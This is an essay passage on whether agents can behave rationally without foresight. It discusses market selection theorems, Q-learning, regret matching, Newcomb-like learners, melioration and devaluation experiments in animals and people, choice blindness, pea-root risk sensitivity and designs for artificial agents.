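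Suppose it rains on half of all days. Each day, Ann and Bob can buy claims that pay out if the next day is wet and claims that pay out if it is dry. Ann splits her money equally between the two. Bob thinks the chance of rain is 70 per cent, so he puts 70 per cent of his money on rain and the rest on dry weather. They pay the same prices, so the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's is multiplied by 0.5/0.7 after a wet day and by 0.5/0.3 after a dry one. After fifty wet days and fifty dry ones, the ratio has grown about 6,100-fold.

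Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a much more general result. In complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on any possible event, if the economy's total consumption stays within bounds, a trader's survival depends only on how patient she is and how accurate her beliefs are. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, give the intuition. Traders give up wealth in the futures they think impossible to get more in those they think possible. If only one trader is right about which futures are possible, she ends up with all the wealth in the future that happens.

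A more patient trader can end up richer than one with more accurate beliefs. If Ann saves 90 per cent of her wealth every day and Bob saves 99 per cent, the ratio of her wealth to his falls by about 0.8 per cent a day on average. Bob eventually owns nearly everything, and market prices reflect his false belief.

The result can also fail if markets are incomplete. If some traders are too optimistic about a company and bid up its shares, better-informed traders may decide that saving has become too expensive and spend their money now. They then own less and less of the market, although each of their decisions was optimal. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that attitudes to risk do matter if each trader is a negligible part of a very large economy.

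Selection among firms has a similar problem. Blume and Easley report a result by Dutta and Radner (1999) about firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A different policy would give it the best chance of surviving. This counts against Friedman's claim that selection supports the assumption of profit maximisation.

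The traders in the 2006 theorem maximise expected utility, so they have some foresight. The theorem shows which beliefs survive, but not that traders can do without them. But a program that split its money equally every day, with no opinion about the weather, would do exactly as well as Ann. In earlier work on investment rules, Blume and Easley found that the market selects for growth in a trader's share of wealth, whatever the reasons behind her rule. Rational investors can even lose everything to investors whose rules are inconsistent with rationality. But if everyone is as wrong as Bob, nobody takes their money, and prices keep reflecting their false belief.

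### Consistent choice without knowledge

An animal foraging on unfamiliar berries may do better if it behaves as though it ranked them, even though it has no reason to prefer one kind to another. Suppose the berries are red, blue and green, worth 0, 1 and 2 in an unknown order, and the animal meets each pair of colours equally often.

A consistent animal takes red over blue, blue over green, and red over green. An inconsistent one takes red over blue, blue over green, and green over red. In every three meetings, the inconsistent animal eats one berry of each colour, worth 3 in total. The consistent animal eats two red berries and a blue one, worth 5, 4, 4, 2, 2 or 1, depending on which colour is worth what. These six totals also average 3, so neither animal has an advantage yet.

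Suppose that after many meals the animal finds out what the berries are worth, and can move to another valley where it would get 3. The inconsistent animal gains nothing by moving. The consistent animal moves only if it has been getting less than 3, so it averages about 3.67 afterwards.

In *Preferences under ignorance* (2018), Gossner and Kuzmics proved a general version of this. If an agent learns the payoffs only after many choices, and then has an outside option, its best rule is to follow a strict ranking of all the alternatives. In the berry example, almost any strict ranking will do, since the animal knows nothing that favours one colour. Choosing consistently is risky, but the outside option limits the loss. According to Kellogg Insight's *Pick a Rule, Any Rule* (2010), which describes an early version of the research, evolution could have favoured a tendency to follow rules for this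 reason.

An animal could therefore pass a revealed preference test without knowing what any option was worth. But consistency gives no advantage if there is no second valley, or if the second valley is so good that every animal would move there.

### Learning what pays

Selection changes a population by replacing its members, while learning changes the behaviour of one individual. In model-free learning, the individual learns which actions have been rewarded, but not what they lead to. In model-based learning, it learns what actions lead to and chooses by working out the results. A model-free commuter turns left at the bakery because that has usually got her to work quickly, while a model-based commuter does so because she knows the road leads to the bridge. If both hear on the radio that the bridge is closed, the model-based commuter will take another route that morning, but the model-free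 commuter will keep turning left until she has got stuck a few times.

The best-known model-free method is Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, as an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. When it takes the action, receives a reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′, it updates the estimate:

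Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In a simple example, a robot starts two steps from a charger worth 10, with all its estimates at zero, a learning rate (α) of 0.5 and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9. On the first trip it learns only about the second step, whose estimate rises to 5. On the next trip the estimate for the first step rises to 2.25, because it leads to a step the robot now values at 5. If the robot keeps making the trip, the estimates approach 10 for the second step and 9 for the first, even though the first step never produces a reward itself.

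Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the correct values, with probability one, under these conditions:

- there are finitely many situations and actions, and rewards are bounded;
- the current situation and action fix the probabilities of the next situation and reward, and these probabilities never change;
- the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often;
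- the learning rates for each action add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

A learning rate of 1/n on the nth try satisfies the last condition. Once the estimates are correct, a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate does as well as one that knew all the probabilities and calculated the best plan.

By the standard of success, the robot is then an individual that behaves rationally without foresight. Its estimate of future reward could be called foresight, but only in a limited sense, because the estimate for the first step contains no information about a charger. If someone unplugs the charger in front of the robot, it will still set off down the corridor. A person wrote the update rule and decided what counts as a reward, but did not need to know where the charger was.

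Autonomy is harder to rule out. The robot has open options on the modest reading, because its behaviour depends on an internal comparison. List would presumably reply that we can explain that behaviour by the stored numbers alone.

The guarantee also requires the learner to keep trying actions that have gone badly, and it holds only in the limit, however long that takes. With a learning rate of 1/n, the learner will also respond very slowly if the charger moves, because the thousandth experience changes an estimate by only a thousandth of the surprise. A constant learning rate keeps the learner responsive, but its estimates then never settle if the rewards are partly random.

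### Learning among other learners

The probabilities do not stay fixed if the other players are learning as well. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell dealt with this case in "A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium" (2000). In their procedure, regret matching, each player looks back at the occasions when she took her most recent action, j, and works out how much more she would have earned by taking another action, k. Averaged over all t periods so far, her regret is

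R(j, k) = max{0, (1/t) × Σ [u(k, others) − u(j, others)]},

where the sum covers the periods in which she took j, and u is her payoff given what the others did. She switches to k with probability R(j, k)/μ, where μ is a fixed number large enough to make switching fairly rare. Otherwise she repeats j.

Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing every day. A driver scores 2 for going while the other stops, 0 for stopping, and −4 for a collision. In 20 days one driver has stopped 12 times, including today. On 9 of those days the other driver also stopped, so she would have gained 18 by going. On the remaining 3 days she would have lost 12 by going. Her average regret is therefore (18 − 12)/20, or 0.3. If μ is 10, her chance of going tomorrow is 0.3/10, or 3 per cent.

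Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player uses regret matching, the frequencies of the combinations of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee could draw a combination at random and privately tell each player her part, and nobody would gain by disobeying. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees red knows that the other has green, so she does best to stop. The players approach such patterns without needing a referee or having to predict each other, though they may never settle on a single equilibrium.

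No correlated equilibrium includes a strictly dominated action, so regret matchers would eventually almost stop playing Twin. Each time a player used Twin, Scissors would have earned her d more, and her regret adds up these differences whichever strategies are popular at the time. Hofbauer and Sandholm's players keep returning to Twin because they respond only to current earnings. Players who remember past play can therefore avoid dominated strategies with less foresight than seemed necessary.

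Regret matching requires a player to know, afterwards, what her other actions would have earned. Hart and Mas-Colell removed this requirement in a 2001 paper. Players who observe only their own payoffs can estimate their regrets by experimenting, and they come close to correlated equilibrium.

However, regret matchers do badly in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting would always have earned them more, given what the other player did, so they end up defecting and earning 1 each. The procedure doesn't account for how defecting in one round may affect what the other player does in later rounds. Players who foresee that effect, and care enough about future rounds, can keep each other cooperating and earn 3 each.

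### The learner and the predictor

Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent should do in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes.

Causal decision theorists tell the agent to take both boxes, because the money is already in place and taking both always brings $1,000 more than taking one. Evidential decision theorists tell the agent to take the action with the best expected result, given that the agent takes it. They recommend taking one box, because people who do so get $900,000 on average, while people who take both get $101,000.

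In "Doing What Has Worked Well in the Past Leads to Evidential Decision Theory" (2018), Caspar Oesterheld concluded that an agent with no decision theory, only a habit of repeating what has worked, learns to choose as evidential decision theory recommends when it faces Newcomb-like problems repeatedly. The agent averages about $900,000 when it takes one box and $101,000 when it takes both, so it learns to take one. These averages estimate the same quantities that evidential decision theory compares.

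The result depends on what the predictor responds to. Suppose it detects only the agent's general tendency, and the agent usually takes one box but occasionally takes both as an experiment. On those occasions the million is still there, so the agent collects $1,001,000 and taking both starts to look better. Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse (2021) proved in "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" that in such cases learners of the Q-learning type can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best available once the predictor expects that policy, and that in some problems they never settle on one.

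In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has learned to take one box does better than one that takes both. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still call taking one box irrational, because she is judging the reasoning that would support it. But the learner did no such reasoning, so the standard of sound deliberation doesn't apply to it.

### Conditions for success without foresight

These processes need repetition, because a single result may be luck. They need variation, because learning, like selection in Alchian's account, cannot favour an untried option. They also need feedback, in the form of offspring, profits or rewards that depend on what the agent did. The environment must also change slowly compared with how fast the population or the learner adapts. Weather that varies from one generation to the next does not harm Brennan and Lo's randomisers, but if the odds of rain changed,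 they would keep matching the old odds until types with a better f had multiplied.

Under selection, a lineage can survive the deaths of many members and end up with the behaviour of the survivors, but an individual cannot learn from an error that kills it. The Q-learning theorem therefore does not cover environments with fatal mistakes, because it requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often.

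An agent making a one-off decision has no earlier round to learn from, and an agent in a novel situation may have plenty of experience but not the relevant kind. A Q-learner that enters a room for the first time has only its initial value estimates. Programmers can make it generalise from rooms that look similar, but the convergence theorem above doesn't cover this, and those rooms may have different exits. A model-based agent can combine things it already knows, as when someone who has studied a building's floor plan escapes a fire through a door she has never used.

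The animals that always nested in the valley had the best record of any type for thirteen generations, and their results gave no sign of the flood. A planner who knew that it could rain would have put some nests on the plateau, but one who had seen only those thirteen sunny generations might not have known.

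## Experiments on animals and people

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that real animals and people learn much as the learners in these theorems do. If a hungry rat happens to press a lever and food arrives, the rat will press the lever more often, whether or not it expects anything. In *Selection by consequences*, Skinner (1984) described this process, operant conditioning, as a second kind of selection. Natural selection preserves traits that helped an animal's ancestors reproduce, while conditioning preserves actions that have brought rewards in the animal's own lifetime. Skinner noted that inherited behaviour works well only in environments like those in which it evolved. Conditioning lets an animal adjust to a new environment, but only after the animal has encountered it.

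### Autonomous man

In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) attacked what he called "autonomous man", the inner person we credit with beliefs and decisions. He argued that when we change someone's beliefs or preferences, we change only how likely she is to act in certain ways. A woman who has often walked across a floor without incident will readily do so again. She may say that she has faith in the floor, but Skinner considered this feeling a by-product of her history that does not explain why she walks across it.

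Skinner also attributed reasoning about consequences to conditioning. If we explain to a child that cutting towards himself is dangerous, he may start to use the knife properly before he has ever cut himself, which looks like foresight. Skinner argued that the explanation works only because the child has already had a great deal of conditioning with instructions, which we overlook.

The reply is too easy. Nobody can reconstruct the child's history, so a Skinnerian can attribute any apparent foresight to some forgotten reward. Economists face the same complaint when they invent a utility function to fit whatever a person does. An experimenter can test the Skinnerian explanation by controlling an animal's history and then changing something that matters only to an animal that looks ahead.

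Skinner was as dismissive of autonomy as of foresight. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 1* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021), he argued that we appeal to autonomous man only where we lack a better explanation, and will do so less as we learn more about behaviour. List also thinks we should believe in free choice only if our best explanations require it, but he and Skinner disagree about whether psychologists will stop needing it. According to Epstein (1991), Skinner was a strict determinist who still regarded organisms as active, because past rewards select behaviour that no obvious stimulus triggers. A rat with two levers can therefore have open options on the modest reading, even if Skinner was right about everything else.

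### The matching law and melioration

The Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein looked for a law that would predict how animals divide their time between rewards. In Herrnstein (1990), *Rational Choice Theory*, he reports that several hundred experiments, mostly on animals, approximately fit the matching law:

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the amounts of behaviour an animal devotes to two options, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards it gets from them. A pigeon that gets 40 of its 60 food rewards from the left key will make about two-thirds of its pecks there. Each peck then earns the same on average, whichever key it lands on.

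Herrnstein explained matching by melioration, the tendency to shift towards whichever option is currently more rewarding. The shifting stops when the options are equally rewarding or one has displaced the rest. A meliorator needs to know only how rewarding each option has been lately. If those rewards don't depend on how often it takes each option, it ends up with the better one, as a textbook maximiser would.

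Choosing whichever option is working better can give a worse overall result when choosing an option changes how well it works. Herrnstein asked people to imagine a tennis player whose opponent has come to the net. A lob wins the point 90 per cent of the time if it is a surprise and 10 per cent if the opponent fully expects it. A passing shot wins 40 per cent of the time as a surprise and 30 per cent when expected. Almost everyone said they would use whichever shot was working better at the time. This leads to two-thirds lobs, with both shots winning about 37 per cent of the time. A player who lobbed only 39 per cent of the time would win about 44 per cent of these points overall. But her lobs would win far more often than her passing shots, so she would have to keep resisting the urge to lob more.

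Pigeons make a similar mistake. In an experiment by Heyman and Herrnstein (1986), two sources delivered food at irregular intervals. The clock for one source ran only while the pigeon was working at it. The clock for the other ran all the time, and any food that came due waited for the pigeon to collect it. The best policy was to work mostly at the first source and occasionally check the second. Two pigeons that started close to this policy drifted away from it over several weeks, which reduced the food they earned by more than a third. Over the whole experiment, the pigeons earned less than they would have by dividing their time at random. Herrnstein adds that wild pied wagtails near Oxford make the same kind of error when foraging.

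Melioration has problems even as a theory of animal behaviour. Gallistel, in *Deconstructing law of effect*, objects that nobody has turned it into a model that captures the details of matching, partly because it is unclear over what period an animal averages its returns. *Choice in Transition* (1988) reports pigeon experiments that contradicted melioration's predictions about how preferences change. For example, when neither option was rewarded any longer, the pigeons' preference between them stayed the same.

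### A case where melioration halves earnings

Suppose a player repeatedly chooses between A and B, and x is the share of her last ten choices that were A. Option A pays 6 − 4x and option B pays 4 − 4x. A always pays 2 more than B, so a meliorator moves to A and stays there. Once x reaches 1, she earns 2 per choice. If she always took B, x would be 0 and she would earn 4.

Each choice of A gains her 2 immediately, but it also raises x by a tenth for the next ten choices, which lowers her earnings by 0.4 each time, or 4 in all. Like Alchian's grasshopper, which has to go down before it can reach a higher peak, she does worse at first if she switches from A to B. Her first B earns nothing, the next earns 0.4, and the first ten together earn 18, when ten more As would have earned 20. The eleventh B makes up the loss, and each B after that earns her 2 more than she would have got by staying with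 A.

A person can learn to prefer B without foresight if she has a good enough memory and a great deal of practice. A Q-learner that treats each possible sequence of its last ten choices as a separate situation has 1,024 situations, and the convergence theorem then applies. With a discount factor of 0.9, each choice of A gains 2 now but loses about 2.3 later, so the learner will eventually prefer B. If it instead treats every occasion as the same situation, A always looks better by 2, and it settles on A as the meliorator does.

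Taking A away would double the meliorator's earnings. Herrnstein and Drazen Prelec used a similar model to explain why some addicts do better by giving up a drug completely than by trying to limit it. An extra option can harm an agent who is free to choose but looks only at current returns, though not a consistent agent who foresees all the results of taking it, since she can ignore it.

### What Herrnstein meant by "necessary"

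Herrnstein subtitled his article on rational choice theory "Necessary but Not Sufficient". He thought the theory necessary as a standard, because without it we can't work out how much better we might have done. He thought it insufficient because it describes actual behaviour poorly. He was not using the subtitle to say whether rational behaviour requires a rational chooser.

He compared it to the algebra that George Boole published in 1854 as an account of the laws of thought. Boole's algebra did not describe how people think very well, but it turned out to be an excellent calculus for reasoning, and engineers later based computers on it. Herrnstein's view is compatible with the claim that pigeons can behave successfully without foresight, as they do whenever melioration happens to lead to the best option, and also with the claim that people cannot.

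One of his riddles bears more directly on the sufficiency claim. Many people would rather have $100 tomorrow than $115 a week later, but would rather have $115 in 53 weeks than $100 in 52. They are free to choose, and the riddle tells them exactly what they will get and when. Herrnstein had only informal evidence about these particular sums, but he relates the pattern to experiments suggesting that people and animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. In a simple version, a reward of size M after a delay of D days has the value

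M/(1 + kD).

If k is 0.05, $100 tomorrow is worth about $95 now, and $115 a week later is worth about $82. If the $100 is a year away and the $115 is a week after that, they are worth about $5.20 and $5.90. Someone who discounts this way will choose the larger sum a year in advance, then want to switch when the smaller one is a day away. Her preferences are inconsistent even though she chooses freely and foresees the outcomes.

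### The money machine

Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, tested melioration on students and other volunteers at Harvard and Chicago. Subjects played with a "money machine" on a computer screen, pressing one of two keys to drop a coin from the left or right hopper. The amount each hopper paid, or how fast it paid, depended on the subject's recent choices. Subjects typically earned about $10 in an hour or less, and someone who always maximised would have earned about 50% more than someone who always meliorated.

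The experiments built on an earlier one by Herrnstein and others, in which 17 people earned a few cents for each key press and then had to wait. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew longer as key 1's share of the last ten choices rose. Someone who always used key 1 waited six seconds each time, compared with four for someone who always used key 2. All but one person used key 1 more often, and nobody found the best policy.

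In the 1993 experiments, people did better when the effects of their choices were easier to detect. The first experiment had 64 subjects, whose payoffs depended on either their last 6 choices or their last 20. Subjects averaged 0.81 with the shorter history and 0.67 with the longer one, on an index where 1 is the best mix of choices and 0 is the meliorating mix.

The form of the payoff mattered more. In one experiment the right hopper always gave the better coin at that moment, but using it made both hoppers worse. When the better coin dropped two seconds sooner, subjects chose the right hopper nearly 80 per cent of the time. When the better coin was instead worth 0.3 cents more, they chose the right hopper only about 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because people can compare numbers on a screen more easily than delays.

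Subjects might have understood the trap but been too impatient to avoid it. To test this, Herrnstein and colleagues told subjects in one condition that every coin that dropped would cost them a cent. They now wanted coins to drop slowly, which they could achieve by repeatedly choosing the faster coin, so impatience would have helped them. They did only slightly better than when they were earning coins, and the difference was not quite statistically significant.

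In the last experiment, three groups of twelve people received different instructions. One group got no hint. Another was told that repeated choices might affect how fast the dispensers paid. The third was told which dispenser would speed both up with repeated use and which would slow both down.

| Hint | Choices of the dispenser that was faster at the time, final third of the session | Subjects close to the best policy |
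|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 0 of 12 |
| General | 73% | 1 of 12 |
| Specific | 40% | 3 of 12 |

Some people who had received a hint could state a sensible rule afterwards but had not followed it. Others said they had not believed the instructions, or had come to doubt them because of their results. Their doubts were more reasonable than they may sound, because the specific hint covered which way each dispenser would change the speed, but not whether the eventual gain would outweigh the two seconds they lost every time. People given the general hint got worse with practice, choosing the tempting dispenser 58 per cent of the time in the first two-thirds of the session and 73 per cent in the last third.

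### Were the players irrational?

Staddon (1992), in *Rationality, melioration and law-of-effect models for choice*, replied that Herrnstein had overstated both the faults of economic models and the merits of melioration. He considered melioration poorly defined and rational choice too flexible. The game with A and B shows this flexibility. If a player cares 15 per cent less about each choice than about the one before it, choosing A every time maximises her discounted earnings. An economist can therefore describe the meliorator as perfectly rational but extremely impatient, although it is hard to believe that anyone discounts money so steeply over a few seconds.

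Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, defend the players differently, by asking what a player could reasonably have concluded from her past choices and rewards. Twelve students made 800 choices each, with a chance of winning two cents every time. Dividing the payoffs of A and B above by six gives the probabilities of winning in this game. Always choosing the equivalent of B would have earned $10.67 on average, and always choosing the equivalent of A $5.33. The students averaged $7.72. Seven of them significantly favoured A and three favoured B.

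Sims and colleagues then built an ideal learner that uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after every choice. It isn't given the number of past choices that affect the payoffs, which histories are equivalent, or how likely each option is to pay in any given situation. After fewer than 200 choices, it would calculate that A was better in the long run. If it tried the two options equally often and at random, it would need more than 20,000 choices to identify B as better. A person would need about 24 hours in the laboratory to make that many choices.

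The figure of 20,000 depends on how open-minded the learner is at the start and how it explores. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to expect straight-line relationships, which would help players here because the true relationship is a straight line. A learner that repeats its last choice three times out of four would understand the game after roughly 800 choices, because it would stay with B long enough to see the payoffs rise. But nothing in the game suggests exploring this way.

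This is a good defence of most of the players. It judges them by how well they drew conclusions from their evidence instead of by how much they earned, so Herrnstein can still be right that they failed by the standard of success. It doesn't fully explain the people who stated a good rule and broke it. Sims and colleagues also report that many learning rules lead to melioration if the learner represents the situation wrongly, as the Q-learner did when it treated every occasion as the same. The experiments are consistent with the theorems on this point, since people and pigeons do well by following past rewards when those rewards are a fair guide to the future, and badly when their own choices change the payoffs in ways they don't keep track of.

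### Making the reward worthless

None of this shows whether an animal that presses a lever expects food. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this in "Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation" (1981). They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind free in the same box. Then they gave the rats one of the two kinds without the lever and made them ill with an injection, so that they came to dislike that kind. Finally, they put the rats back in the box with the lever but no food.

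Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free ones. The final test had to be without food, because if pressing had produced the disgusting pellets, the rats could have learned from that to stop. No press had ever had a bad result, so to press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that the lever brings these pellets and that these pellets are nasty. The comparison with rats that disliked the free pellets rules out the simpler explanation that the illness put the rats off the box in general.

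This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reward only strengthens the action before it. A model-free learner stores a value for pressing the lever, and nothing that happens away from the lever can change it. The rats behaved more like the model-based commuter who hears on the radio that the bridge is closed.

Rats can also lose this sensitivity. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. Both groups had been successful during training, and an observer who saw only those sessions could not have told which rats were acting on an expectation of food.

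The overtrained rats therefore come close to a counterexample to the necessity claim, if rational behaviour means success. While the pellets were good, the rats got what they needed by pressing, even though their pressing no longer depended on how much they wanted the pellets. But similar rats were goal-directed after 100 pellets, so foresight may have helped the overtrained rats acquire the habit. Their pressing shows that a successful action can continue without foresight, but not that it can begin without it.

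### Doubts about human habits

People seem to have habits too, such as driving towards the office on a Saturday, but psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to produce them in the laboratory. In a 2009 study, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty trained people to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days carried on pressing.

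Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) then tried to induce habits in five experiments, two of which were attempts to repeat the 2009 study. Extra training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of them. Eva Pool and colleagues (2022), working across four laboratories, also found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect might depend on how stressed people were, but that needs a separate test.

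People may form habits and then override them when they have time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise for several days pressing particular keys in response to symbols, then changed which keys were correct. People mostly pressed the new keys when they could take their time, but often pressed the old ones when they had to answer within a fraction of a second. On this view, people in the failed experiments may have had habits, but a slow test with an obvious change gave them a chance to use foresight instead.

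### The two-step task

Devaluation can show only whether an action is sensitive to its outcome at one moment. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a game that tests for planning at every turn, described in "Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors" (2011). A player first chooses between two symbols, each of which leads to one of two second stages, here called the blue room and the green room. One symbol leads to the blue room seven times in ten and to the green room otherwise, and the other symbol has the reverse odds. Each room has two more options, which pay money with probabilities that slowly change.

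Suppose a player chooses the symbol that usually leads to the green room, ends up in the blue room by chance, and wins. A model-free player will tend to choose the same symbol again, because it was followed by a win. A model-based player will tend to switch, because the win makes the blue room more attractive and the other symbol leads there more often. A loss in the blue room reverses both predictions.

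A model-based player values a symbol by working out where it leads:

value of symbol = 0.7 × (value of its usual room) + 0.3 × (value of the other room),

where the value of a room is the estimated chance of winning with its better option. Daw and colleagues found signs of both kinds of learning in the choices of 17 people. The players were more likely to repeat a choice that had paid, as a model-free learner would be, but how much more likely depended on whether the route to the room had been the usual one. In a model that mixed the two strategies, planning had a weight of about 0.4 in the typical player.

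The mixture may come partly from the instructions. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) showed that players who plan with a mistaken idea of the game can make choices that look partly model-free. When they explained the rules more thoroughly, with a story that gave a reason for each step, people's choices became almost entirely model-based. Conversely, Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan (2015) found by simulation that in some versions of the game, a model-free learner can look like a planner. For instance, it might learn that one symbol tends to be good whenever the blue room has recently given rewards, without working out where the symbol leads.

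A psychologist therefore can't infer foresight from a pattern of choices in this game alone, just as an economist can't infer it from consistent purchases alone. The evidence for planning is strongest when the player responds correctly to something new, because the player has had no chance to learn a rule for it from past rewards.

Players also gained very little by planning in the original game. If the better option in the blue room pays 60 per cent of the time and the better option in the green room pays 40 per cent, a player who knows this and picks the right symbol wins 54 per cent of the time, and one who picks the wrong symbol still wins 46 per cent. Wouter Kool, Fiery Cushman and Samuel Gershman (2016) confirmed by simulation that model-based players of the original game earned no more than model-free ones. They then redesigned the game so that planning would increase earnings, and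 people who planned more did earn more in that version.

Foresight therefore makes an observable difference when the value of an outcome, or the route to it, changes before the agent has experienced the effects. It affects earnings only if the old habit would then earn less. In a stable environment, an agent with foresight and a well-trained agent without it can be indistinguishable. This helps explain why economists who use data from stable markets have rarely had to defend their assumption of foresight.

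### Choice blindness

Autonomy is harder to study than foresight, because no experimenter can rerun the same moment to see whether the subject could have acted differently. Psychologists can at least test whether people know what they chose and why. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this in "Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task". They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but three times he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

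In 354 such trials, people noticed the switch at the time 46 times, or 13 per cent. Including people who claimed afterwards to have noticed something odd raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. People explained choices they had not made in as much detail, and with as much confidence, as choices they had made. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked was not wearing any. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have noticed a trick like this.

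The experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice. If they can do so after a switch, they may also do so in ordinary cases, where the mistake would go unnoticed. So it is risky to infer from someone's explanation that she deliberated soundly. Economists face the same problem when they ask managers why they set their prices. Alchian's questionnaire example avoids it by looking at what happens to the firms.

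The experiment does not show that the original choices were unfree, because the photographs were switched only after people had pointed to one of the two faces. They may well have preferred that face and then forgotten it, or trusted the experimenter more than their memory. List requires that an agent's intentions cause her action, not that she can still identify the result a few seconds later. The experiment also does not show that people would miss a switch that mattered to them. A parent, for example, would presumably notice if she were handed the wrong baby.

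A later study by some of the same researchers (2014) casts more doubt on the idea of settled preferences. After a switch, people who judged the same pairs of faces again tended to favour the face they had been led to believe they had chosen. Revealed preference rests on the assumption that choices reflect existing preferences, but here a false belief about an earlier choice seems to have changed the preference. People still had options and chose between them, but an economist who inferred their original tastes from the second round of choices would have been wrong in some cases.

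### Pea roots and risk

Pea plants have no nervous system, so a sceptic can't attribute their behaviour to hidden foresight, as one could with the rats and people in these experiments. In "Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity" (2016), Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh divided the roots of each pea plant between two pots. One pot had a constant supply of nutrients, and the other had a variable supply with the same average. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was low, and in the constant pot when it was high.

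Biologists had predicted this pattern for animals. If a bird needs 10 seeds to survive the night and a safe patch always yields 8, the bird will die there. A risky patch that yields 4 or 12 with equal probability gives it an even chance of surviving. If both patches instead average 12 seeds, and the risky one yields 8 or 16, the bird should choose the safe one. Dener and colleagues point out that experiments on animals have fitted this theory only weakly, so the pea plants' behaviour matched it better than that of many animals.

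The plants may not be responding to risk as such. Suppose, with invented numbers, that roots grow like this in nutrient solutions of different strengths:

| Strength of solution | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root growth per week | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

In a poor environment, a pot with a constant strength of 1 produces growth of 1 a week, while a pot that alternates between 0 and 2 averages 2. In a rich environment, a constant strength of 3 produces 6, while alternating between 2 and 4 averages 5.5. Roots therefore grow more in the variable pot when nutrients are scarce and more in the constant pot when they are plentiful, though no part of the plant compares the pots or registers their variability. Dener and colleagues accept that effects like this may explain some of their results, and that the mechanism need not have evolved to deal with risk.

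If the explanation is right, the plant has no foresight, and by List's reasoning it has no options either, because the roots' response to nutrients accounts for everything it does. Its growth still fits a theory of good decisions under risk. The experiment does not show that this growth is successful, because it measured where the roots grew and not whether plants that favoured the variable pot in poor soil left more offspring than other plants.

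## What theories of artificial agents assume about choice and foresight

A biologist has to take a pea plant as it comes, but a computer scientist who builds an agent decides how much foresight to give it. In their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig rank the possible designs by sophistication. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) summarise the ranking in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*:

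- A simple reflex agent, such as a thermostat, follows fixed rules about what it senses now.
- A model-based reflex agent also keeps a record of its surroundings, like a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids spots it has already cleaned.
- A goal-based agent works out whether an action will achieve its aim. A robot taxi might compare routes until it finds one that gets the passenger there on time.
- A utility-based agent scores the possible outcomes and takes the action with the highest expected score. The taxi would now weigh time against cost and comfort.

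Engineers treat choosing by consequences as one of several ways to design an agent. Rational choice theory describes the utility-based agent. The goal-based taxi is closer to Simon's house seller, because it stops at the first route that is good enough. The vacuum cleaner with a memory may clean the floor well, but it has no foresight, because its model covers where it has been and not what its actions will lead to.

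### An agent inside its world

A program that looks for the best action needs a way to tell what each action leads to. In Savage's omelet problem, this was the function g, which gives an outcome for every action and state. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that an agent that is part of the world has no such function.

"Embedded Agency" contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller and sees only on the screen, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy, a robot, is part of the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be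 better than the others. She is also smaller than the world, so she can't store a complete model of it. If the world contains another robot running the same program, she may in effect be deciding for both.

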